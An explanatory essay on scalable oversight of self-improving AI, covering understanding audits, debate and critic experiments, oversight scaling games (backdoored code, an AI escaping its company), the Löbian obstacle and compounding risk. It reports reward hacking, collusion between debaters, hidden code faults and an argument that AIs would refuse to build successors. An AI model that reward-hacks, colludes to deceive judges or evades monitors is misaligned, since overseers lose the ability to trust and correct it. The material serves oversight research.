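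Mathematicians can use a result without verifying or understanding its proof. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, has simplified his own research. But nobody has verified that proof yet, and Kim does not know whether anyone understands it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. He finds this very strange. Anyone who builds on the result risks relying on an error, and a computer-checked proof in Lean would largely remove that risk.

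A proof of the Yang–Mills kind would be excellent news for the parts of AI design that people can specify exactly. People can't check the other parts the same way. The physicists could compare a million lines of code with a problem statement that experts had already agreed on, but no such statement exists for the goals an AI system should have.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues break the oversight gap into parts that can change separately. People have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-made work for errors. They distinguish how much oversight the work needs, which they call oversight demand, from how much people achieve:

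oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Another quantity, oversight capacity, covers the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools available for oversight. A company with plenty of capacity can still do little oversight if it decides that reviewing is too slow or too expensive. None of these quantities has a natural unit, so the equation is mainly useful for considering whether each is rising or falling.

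Automation can raise or lower both the need for human checking and people's capacity to do it. It raises the need by producing more work to review and, if it speeds up progress, by making each decision more consequential. The need also depends on whether AI systems make more or fewer errors than people. Automation can reduce capacity if companies employ fewer researchers, or if the remaining ones lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. But researchers who no longer write code have more time to read it. Developers can also consult the extensive logs that AI systems leave, monitor the systems continuously in a way that no employee would tolerate, and use AI tools to help with the checking.

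At the company that He and colleagues studied, demand for review rose at least as fast as the 3.1-fold growth in pull requests, since the changes also got bigger. Human capacity to review them grew by perhaps half. Whether the gap widened depends on how good the AI reviews are. If they are nearly as good as a colleague's, the company may be better protected than before, because AI systems now look at 84 per cent of changes. If they mostly catch trivial mistakes, the gap has grown a great deal.

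Finding out would require a record of errors that got past review. Chan and colleagues note that little such data exists. They propose that companies look back at known defects to see who reviewed them and how long they went unnoticed. They also propose directing an AI system to sabotage an experiment to see whether the usual checks catch it. The second test would estimate d directly, at least for the kinds of sabotage tried.

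### Auditing what people understand

Oversight in this sense requires understanding, which a count of approvals doesn't measure. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed measuring understanding by asking the people responsible. Independent auditors inside an AI company would choose a piece of research, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions. They would study it without telling the team, then call the team to a meeting at short notice.

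The meeting would resemble the oral defence of a thesis and might last ninety minutes. Team members would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they interpreted odd results. They could use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer questions. The auditors would judge only what the team understood when it approved the work. No single person would have to know everything, as long as someone on the team could explain each important part.

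The work would then pass, pass with conditions, or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause development of that work and the release of anything that depended on it until the team had fixed the problem. Repeated failures could force the company to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals would face no punishment, because staff who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

The number of audits follows from the same formula as the rule of three. If a quarter of all projects would fail, the chance of catching at least one in 17 random audits is

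1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 a modest quarterly budget, which is fair if the aim is to detect a widespread loss of understanding. But even if all 17 projects passed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 16 per cent, or nearly one project in six, at 95 per cent confidence. Auditors could improve on this by choosing projects that look risky, such as those on which nobody left comments.

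No AI company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues say that their grading rules are immature, and the worked examples in their paper are fictional. They suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. The company would not have to stop work that failed an audit. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and one criterion for success would be that they agreed at least 90 per cent of the time. Even a good pilot might leave the main question open, because an absence of serious failures could mean either that staff understood their work or that the auditors were bad at detecting when they didn't.

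The proposal has other weaknesses, several of which its authors discuss. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it, and companies under competitive pressure may weaken the rules. The auditors also need to be experts, and if a design is beyond even the best experts, they won't be able to tell a good explanation from one that is merely confident. A strict audit would also reject some sound work. The Yang–Mills committee could not have passed an oral examination on the proof it accepted, but it was probably right to accept it.

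The audit's most important limit is that Bodkin and colleagues deliberately confine it to how people made the system and what their tests found. They do not expect staff to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. The team that added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training could probably have explained its code, its reasons and its encouraging test results, and so passed the audit.

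## Can AI help people check the work of stronger AI?

A team can understand everything it did to build a model and still not know how the model will behave. AI systems could help people check, since they read faster and may notice things that people miss. Researchers usually call this scalable oversight. The main difficulty is choosing the helper. When the designer is itself an AI, a much weaker helper may miss the designer's mistakes, and people may have no more reason to trust an equally strong helper than to trust the designer. Most methods therefore try to get useful information from a helper that people do not fully trust.

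### Critics and smaller pieces

The simplest way for an AI to help is as a critic. The designer submits a change with its code and test results, a second system lists the faults it can find, and a person decides whether each complaint is right. Judging a specific complaint is easier than working out what might be wrong. For example, a buyer of Wentworth's air conditioner could easily put a thermometer in the next room once someone suggested it.

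*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier experiments, from 2022 and 2024, in which AI critics helped people spot flaws in summaries and code. The critics also reported flaws that did not exist. These false alarms matter when real flaws are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed changes are harmful, and that a critic objects to 80 per cent of the harmful changes and 10 per cent of the sound ones. It will object to 8 harmful changes and 99 sound ones, so more than nine in ten of its objections will be wrong. The critic is useful only if people can sort through those objections without losing patience.

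Whether AI help exposes a fault also depends on what people ask for. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising coding agents, includes a task in which the agent's refund logic was wrong but nothing visibly failed. Asking the agent to check its code might not have exposed the error. People had to notice it themselves or read the code.

Another method splits the work into parts small enough to judge. Christiano and two colleagues proposed this method, called iterated amplification, in 2018. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, it combines the answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a harder one. To check a training change, a person might ask one assistant whether the code attaches every rating to the right answer and another whether test questions have leaked into the training data. The assistants can split these questions further.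 The person combines the answers, and developers use the result to train a better assistant, which can then take on larger parts of the work.

Small errors add up in this method. If a verdict depends on 1,000 parts and each answer is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 per cent. Splitting the work can also hide a fault in how the parts combine. If OpenAI is right that GPT-4o's sycophancy came from several changes acting together, checking each change separately could easily have missed it.

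### A debate over one training change

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Christiano also helped propose this method in 2018. Suppose an AI designer suggests the change OpenAI's staff made to GPT-4o, rewarding answers that users rate highly. System A argues for the change, system B argues against it, and only the system the human judge sides with earns a reward.

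A first cites the A/B tests, in which users liked the new model. B answers that users often like flattery, so the tests would look good even if the model had become sycophantic. A replies that the main reward signal still discourages flattery. B then predicts that the new model will agree more often than the old one when a user says something false and hopes for agreement. The judge can test this prediction.

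The judge has her staff try 200 such conversations on both models. Say the old model agrees in 30 and the new one in 58. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4, so B has a strong case. The judge had to recognise that agreeing with false statements was a fair test of what the two sides disputed, but she didn't have to work out how training changed the network.

Debate can also save a lot of checking. If a case rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for five levels, the bottom level has 100,000 claims. Someone splitting the task might have to get all of them checked. In a debate, B picks the claim it rates weakest at each level, and the judge has to settle only the one they reach at the bottom.

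This works only if B can find the weak claim and does expose it. The reward encourages B to do so, but two copies of a misaligned designer might cooperate to deceive the judge instead. Judges must also be more likely to see through a false argument than to be misled by it.

### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments on debate often gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped in those experiments, partly because the debaters could quote the relevant passage. Someone checking design work more often has all the material but doesn't know how to interpret it.

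Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. The adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, so it was wrong about half the time. The researchers ran 448 sessions with each method.

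Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used much stronger debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, in a newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each judge read one debate, with three short turns a side. The experiments had 507 participants in all.

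| Experiment | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate beat the single adviser in both experiments, but the judges still made many mistakes. There were two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. In Carro and colleagues' basic debate, 57.6 per cent of judges were right. The reported percentages imply about 92 judges and a margin of error of about ten points, so this result is not clearly better than guessing. The evidence is stronger when they include the judges who read a debate before discussing it in groups. In that larger set, 61.3 per cent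 of judges were right after the debate, and 75 per cent of the most confident judgements were right. Voting also helped, but group discussion after the debate did not.

The single adviser was also an easy baseline to beat, because it was wrong half the time. Nobody would deploy an adviser like that, and people who rely on a good one may stop looking for its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic case in *Confirmation bias*. They told 192 people that a language model was right most of the time but not always, and gave each of them four difficult questions, three of which the model had answered correctly. People working alone were right 55 per cent of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71 per cent of the time, still below the model's own 75 per cent.

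These overseers would have done better by accepting every answer. But an overseer who accepts everything can't catch bad answers, which is the point of oversight. Showing people arguments for both sides helped them when the model was wrong but brought no clear gain overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The model was old and the methods were simple, and in the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues write that their results support few conclusions about assisted oversight in general.

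### When the judge is also an AI

People cannot judge a debate about every small change, so a company would probably have a weaker, more trusted AI judge most of the debates. The evidence on such judges is mixed. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when told to adopt a human-like persona, more often than people were. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

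Elasky and colleagues had one AI system solve programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic agree or disagree with each answer, and a weaker system judge whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak systems, where the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

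In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer for itself much less often when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's assessment instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test for both problems before relying on a critic.

Judging is harder during training, because the system being trained can learn what the judge likes. This is reward hacking, and GPT-4o's flattery was probably a case of it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge and the judge's approval as the reward. They used the true answers only for measurement.

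Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without one and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a company without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

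But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. That is enough to point out a wrong step in a school competition problem, but may not be enough to explain a subtle flaw in a training method.

### When the designer pulls ahead

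*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger than the overseer. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent trying to get past it.

They scored the players as chess federations do, with Elo ratings. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, because a model may be better at one role than the other. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

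p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Opponents with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points higher wins ten times out of eleven. Engels and colleagues then plotted both ratings against each model's general strength, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted a line for each role to show how much performance in that role improves as general strength increases. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

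| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would score 50 per cent, while a random player would almost never win the other games. None of the four results would be good enough for a company that had to be confident in each successor.

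The lines are more encouraging. In debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Mafia and the wargame, overseers also gained more from general strength than their opponents did, but they could still lose badly if they started far behind.

Backdoor code is the closest of the four to checking design work, and there the opponents gained more from being stronger. Stronger models hid faults more successfully mainly because more of their altered programs worked as intended. Among the faults that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice. Real faults may be harder to find, though, because these only had to fit in a short program and many would have been obvious to a person.

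The success rates already assume that oversight proceeds in the best number of steps. Instead of having a weak system oversee a much stronger one, developers could have it oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that system to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so with n steps the chance of overall success is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

More steps make each step easier but create more chances to fail. Which effect is larger depends on whether the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally strong. The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to three invented cases in which gains in general strength help both sides equally.

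| Overseer's advantage at equal strength | Total gap to cover | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 points | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 400 points | 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% | 44.0% |
| 400 points | 1,200 points | 1.0% | 5.8% | 16.8% | 19.2% |

An overseer with no advantage should take the whole gap in one step, and will probably lose. With an advantage, taking several steps can help a lot, as in the last row, but the chance of success may still be poor. Engels and colleagues prove that as the overseer's advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches the total gap multiplied by ln 10/400, or about one step for every 174 points. A self-improvement cycle made of many small changes might therefore be easier to oversee than one with a few large jumps, as long as the overseer starts with a clear advantage.

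This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a flaw missed at one step could corrupt the overseer at the next. The experiments also used no human overseers, and the opponents behaved badly because Engels and colleagues told them to.

Even a reliable check is likely to fail eventually if developers depend on it often enough. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of failing disastrously, the chance of getting through 69 checks safely is about one half. Developers would reach 69 checks in about 16 years if they built a successor every 12 weeks, or in less than three years if they built one every two weeks.

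### Whether the checkers keep pace

The main hope for assisted oversight is that checkers will improve along with designers, because both are AI systems. A 2022 experiment that Elasky and colleagues cite found that better models are better critics, but also that they produce work that is harder to criticise. So the improvement of checkers alone doesn't show that they will keep up with designers.

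Speed is also a problem if people stay involved. In the toy model, a team that needs two weeks per check falls behind after seven improvements. If AI assistants did 80 per cent of every check instantly, people would need only two working days per design. They would still fall behind after 13 improvements, less than seven weeks later than without the assistants. To keep pace indefinitely, the assistants would have to take over more and more of the judgement as well as the reading.

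#### Shared blind spots

An AI assistant is of little use for checking a design if it makes the same mistakes as the designer. Suppose each is wrong on 10 per cent of questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 per cent and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent. If they instead agree on 91 per cent, both are wrong on 5.5 per cent, and the assistant misses more than half of the designer's errors.

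*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond chance, including whether two models chose the same wrong answer. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

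These were multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, and critics may behave differently when they examine a long piece of work. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accurate models, and models from the same developer, share more errors.

One option is to have a model from another company check the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing made by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also worked alone and excluded one set of records because their origin was uncertain. At best, the study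 gives modest support for mixing models.

Another reply is that a model can catch mistakes in review that it makes when writing. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this on 89 programs that AI models had written and a mathematical tool had proved insecure. When each model was asked to review its own programs for security problems, the models recognised 70 of the 89 as insecure. Every program was faulty, so a model that called everything insecure would have scored perfectly. The models also knew what kind of fault to look for, which a checker doesn't know in the hardest cases.

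People might provide the missing independence, since they probably make different mistakes from AI systems. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier success for assisted oversight and concluded that people had probably helped by knowing things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

A checker can also look for errors in the designer's written reasoning, but in September 2026 OpenAI said its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

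#### The last disputed step

A debate is useful only if it ends in a question the judge can settle. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an early experiment with human judges, acknowledged that the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge, leaving a stalemate. In the example about users' ratings, B found a test that took 200 conversations. Suppose B had claimed instead that the new model would train its own successor to seek approval. A could deny it, and no quick experiment would show who was right.

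A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it is wrong somewhere but can't find where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In prover-estimator debate, a newer method designed to deal with this problem, one system breaks its case into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, so it doesn't have to locate the exact mistake. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) reports a proof that an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The proof assumes stability, which means roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those estimates. Nobody knows how often arguments about AI design have this property.

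The judge could also reject any change whose defenders cannot reduce the dispute to something she can check, but this would rule out good designs, just as accepting only checkable programs would.

#### Help where it is least needed

Most of the clearest successes come from mathematics and programming, where a program could have checked the answers anyway. Researchers choose such tasks because they need the right answers to measure whether the help worked. But Elasky and colleagues leave it to others to test the hypothesis that their results carry over to work no program can check.

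A similar pattern appears in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which asked 45 scientists to assess AI and human reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for going through the code and finding discrepancies. One thought that checking the code was the only thing the AI reviewers did better than the human ones. These are individual comments, but they suggest that AI help was most impressive on the part of a paper that is easiest to check.

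The experiments with human judges are a partial answer, since no program could have settled claims about COVID-19 or supersonic aircraft. The judges didn't know the answers, but experts did. Researchers call this arrangement sandwiching, because the people being tested know less than the experts and may know less than the AI system that helps them. It lets researchers measure how much AI helps on questions that need judgement, and a company could apply it to design work. The company could train a model with a hidden flaw, tell one group of staff what the flaw is, and see whether another group can find it with the help of AI. But no experts yet know whether a successor will keep its goals through many further rounds of redesign, so there are no expert answers to compare against on that question.

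## What could a skilled AI designer still get wrong about its successors?

An AI that designs its own successors also has to judge whether they will keep its goals, and it has no experts to ask either. According to Dewey, a machine that is very good at design could still fail by not solving the tiling problem or by balancing risk differently than people would want. The tiling problem comes from mathematical logic and is easiest to see in an agent much simpler than any real AI.

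### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own proofs

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, works roughly like an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action is good. Such an agent uses a proof system, which is a fixed set of assumptions and rules for deriving one statement from others. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), one part of the machine's program acts in the world while another searches for a replacement program and a proof that the replacement would do better. If the search succeeds, the replacement takes over.

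Now suppose that the agent is considering a faster successor that uses the same proof system. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, since an agent that could do so would hardly need a successor. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be good.

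The agent can confirm the first statement by reading the successor's code. But the two share a proof system, so the second statement amounts to saying that the agent's own proofs are always right. If □P means "the system can prove P", the agent needs to establish, for every statement P, that

□P → P

or "if the system can prove P, then P is true". This looks harmless, but in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a surprising theorem about any proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic:

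If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

A system can therefore prove that its proofs of P are reliable only if it can already prove P. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose that the hypothesis is false but nobody knows this. If the system could prove even the modest claim that the hypothesis is true if the system can prove it, then it could also prove the hypothesis itself, which is false.

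The theorem depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If the system can prove L, then P", where P can be anything, such as "1 = 2". An agent that trusted all its own proofs could reason as follows:

1. Suppose that the system can prove L.
2. Then it can also prove that it can prove L, because checking a proof is a routine calculation.
3. L states that if the system can prove L, then P. Putting this together with step 2, the system can prove P.
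4. The agent trusts its proofs, so P is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if the system can prove L, then P. That is exactly what L states, so the agent has now proved L.
6. Since the system can prove L, P is true.

If an agent's proof system assumes that everything it proves is true, the agent can prove that 1 = 2. From that contradiction it can prove anything, so it would approve every possible action, including building a disastrous successor. An agent with a consistent proof system has to give up that assumption, but then it can't complete the argument for building its successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

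The difficulty arises even if the agent builds nothing. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, notes that an agent might find a short proof that some action can be proved good, when the proof that it is good is astronomically long. Unless the agent trusts its own system, it can't act on the short proof. The difficulty also extends beyond mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most formal models of agents are built on, become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences like L. The paper offers two replacements that avoid this.

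### Weaker successors and weaker trust

A simple way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker proof system, since the theorem doesn't prevent an agent with a stronger system from approving one with a weaker system. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let S₁ be S₀ with the added assumption that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same assumption about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, and so on down to S₀, but an agent that uses S₀ can't approve another that uses S₀. Starting with S₅₀ allows 50 generations of successors, but each can prove less than its parent, however fast it runs.

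Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline. One uses an endless series of systems, each of which can verify the next. The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* says that such methods only partially address the underlying puzzle, and it leaves open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should approve a successor. A proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, but new evidence can overturn an estimate that an action is probably good. Any real AI has to work with estimates, so this open problem matters more in practice than the Löbian obstacle.

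In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that uses this method learns to trust its later beliefs without assuming that they are always right. But the method is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees mostly concern the long run, whereas a designer must judge one successor at a particular time.

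*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that no consistent system can fully certify its successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that adding AI supervisors doesn't remove the problem. If a second AI checks the first, a third checks the second, and all of them can modify themselves, somebody still has to establish that the top one will check correctly after its next modification. The paper proves that no general method can decide this. Like Wentworth's example of programs that might never stop, however, the proof concerns only methods that must work in every case. Designers might still be able to build restricted kinds of successors and supervisors that they can check.

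### A checker that can replace itself

Milawa, the theorem prover with replaceable verifiers, is a working example of such a restriction. The proof that a user supplies for a new verifier, V₂, only compares it with the old one, V₁, and doesn't require V₁ to prove that its own theorems are true. V₂ and later verifiers save work, but if V₁ is sound, they pass only theorems that V₁ could have passed too.

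Fallenstein explains that this works because a protected outer layer makes each replacement. If V₂ itself decided which successors to accept, the proof would have to cover those decisions too, and the obstacle would return.

An AI that acts in the world can't copy this so easily. Milawa only has to produce theorems of the original system, so comparing the verifiers is enough. An agent needs its successor's actions to be good, and knowing that its own system could have proved them good helps only if that system is right. The AI must also be unable to change the outer layer. Milawa's verifiers can't modify it, but an AI that writes code and has network access might find a way to change the machine that the layer runs on.

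Fallenstein expected real systems to reserve something like formal proof for decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic. An AI that writes a database program, for example, could choose its algorithms by informal judgement and then prove that the finished code meets its specification.

### Trust based on evidence

Christiano thinks the demand for proof is misguided. People have no axiom stating that their own reasoning is correct. To the extent that they trust themselves, it is because they have seen that they are often right. In his Arbital post, he suggests that an agent should treat its own judgement like the view of a wise peer, as evidence that may be strong but that new considerations can overturn.

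*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which Christiano co-wrote, explores this idea more formally. It discusses a procedure that estimates quantities from arguments short of proof and revises its estimates when given better arguments. Suppose the procedure learns that there is an argument, which it hasn't seen, that some quantity is large. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate immediately. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, because the procedure can always revise the estimate later. Such an agent could act on Weaver's short proof. However, the paper only calls this self-trust plausible.

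Christiano also considers whether an AI could pass on a defect in its standards of reasoning. If its makers leave out some pattern of reasoning that people accept, the AI may regard that pattern as an error and build successors that reject it too. He doubts that the defect would last, because a reasoner that wants accurate predictions will adopt whatever patterns predict well. His argument is convincing for predictions that the AI can soon test, but less so for a prediction about what the fifth successor will do, because the AI that made it may no longer be in charge when anyone learns the answer.

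Yudkowsky wanted something like proof because tests leave a separate chance of disaster with every change. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, relying on a thousand proofs is as safe as relying on one. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that a proof about the outside world also depends on assumptions about how likely various observations are, and those assumptions could be wrong. It adds that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic, a point that has grown stronger since.

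No leading company's AI approves successors by proof, and Yudkowsky acknowledged from the start that the agents in the tiling paper are very far from how a realistic AI would work. A present-day AI designer would more likely go wrong by relying on a measure that doesn't quite capture the goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result in which a system lowers its true score by improving a substitute for it, even though its goals never change. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings was one such step. In a self-improvement cycle, every step could add a little more drift, and a proof that the system's written goal had stayed the same would not reveal that drift.

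### Small risks over many changes

Suppose that each change has an independent chance p of introducing a harmful error that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such error in n changes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Changes | Total risk at 1% per change | Total risk at 0.1% per change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63.2% |

To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over 20 changes, the designer would have to cut the risk of each change to about one in 2,000.

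A designer could know all this and still take too much risk. Suppose that each change makes a system 30 per cent more efficient but has a 1 per cent chance of ruining everything. If the designer treats value as proportional to efficiency, each change multiplies the expected value by 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.29, so the next change always looks worthwhile. After 20 changes the expected value is about 155 times its starting value. After 100 it is about 90 billion times its starting value, even though there is a 63 per cent chance that the system has been ruined by then.

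People would probably want to stop much earlier. Once AI has cured most diseases, a further 30 per cent gain in efficiency might make people's lives only 0.5 per cent better. Another change would then multiply the expected value by 0.99 × 1.005, which is just under 1, so it would no longer be worth the risk. The designer has the probabilities right but overrates how much further progress is worth to people.

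#### Christiano's replies

Christiano expects the total risk to be much lower than these figures suggest, partly because he expects only tens of changes and thinks related changes tend to fail together. For example, suppose half of the 1 per cent risk per change comes from a single flaw in the method, which spoils either every change or none, and the other half is independent for each change. The total risk over 20 changes is then about 10 per cent instead of 18. If the whole risk came from the shared flaw, the total would stay at 1 per cent however many changes the designer made.

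He makes a different assumption about supervision, arguing that an unexpected situation is unlikely to defeat several supervisory systems at once. The two assumptions can both be true, but this one is harder to defend if the supervisors are earlier versions of the system they watch, because a flaw that spoils every change could easily stop every supervisor from noticing the problem.

Christiano's most important reply is that the really dangerous errors should be rare. An ordinary bug makes a program behave badly, so somebody notices it. A dangerous one leaves the program behaving almost exactly as intended but subtly changes its goals, perhaps making it try to hide the change. A programmer is unlikely to write such an error by accident.

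This is more reassuring about hand-written code than about a trained network. Training removes behaviour that scores badly, so the faults that survive tend to be those that don't hurt the score. Christiano also points out that developers can choose robustly good designs, where a small mistake wouldn't produce a deceptive system. But developers who train a network don't choose its weights, and they have no reliable way to tell how close it is to a deceptive one.

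#### Rivals

Caution takes time, and Christiano agrees that this could matter if less careful competitors are racing ahead. Suppose that one project can make 20 changes quickly at a risk of 1 per cent each, or slowly at 0.1 per cent each. If it works quickly, it will certainly beat its rivals, but its total risk is 18.2 per cent. If it works slowly, its own changes are only 2 per cent likely to go wrong, but there is a chance q that a rival gets there first. If a rival's victory would be as bad as ruin, going slowly is better only when

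q + (1 − q) × 0.02 < 0.182

which means that q must be below about 17 per cent.

This answer depends heavily on how bad a rival's victory would be. If it would be only half as bad as ruin, the project should go slowly as long as q is below about 34 per cent. An AI that exaggerated the danger from rivals would rush, and its makers might encourage it because they share its fear. To balance risk as people would want, the AI has to judge the competitors' intentions and the likely effects of their success, which are largely political and moral questions.

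### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

An AI that understood these dangers might refuse to build a successor at all. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. A more capable successor threatens the AI that builds it, just as a more capable AI threatens people, because its goals may be different.

Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, imagines an AI that was trained to make paper clips, earned its rewards by bending metal, and came to care more about the bending than the clips. If it trains a successor on the same reward, the successor may discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to care about casting. The successor makes more paper clips but is a disaster from the first AI's point of view.

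Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they have seen it in small systems. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When the researchers put it in a game with twice as many keys as chests, it gathered every key before it opened the last chest, though half the keys were worthless. Copying the written reward into a successor would therefore not copy the goals the first AI had learned.

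Whether the AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself and aligning a successor. Salib expects it to acquire them in that order, because most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at roughly human level would then want to pause until it could align its successors, which would give people time to solve alignment as well. If AIs found alignment easier than self-improvement, they would have no reason to pause, but Salib thinks people would then probably solve alignment soon too.

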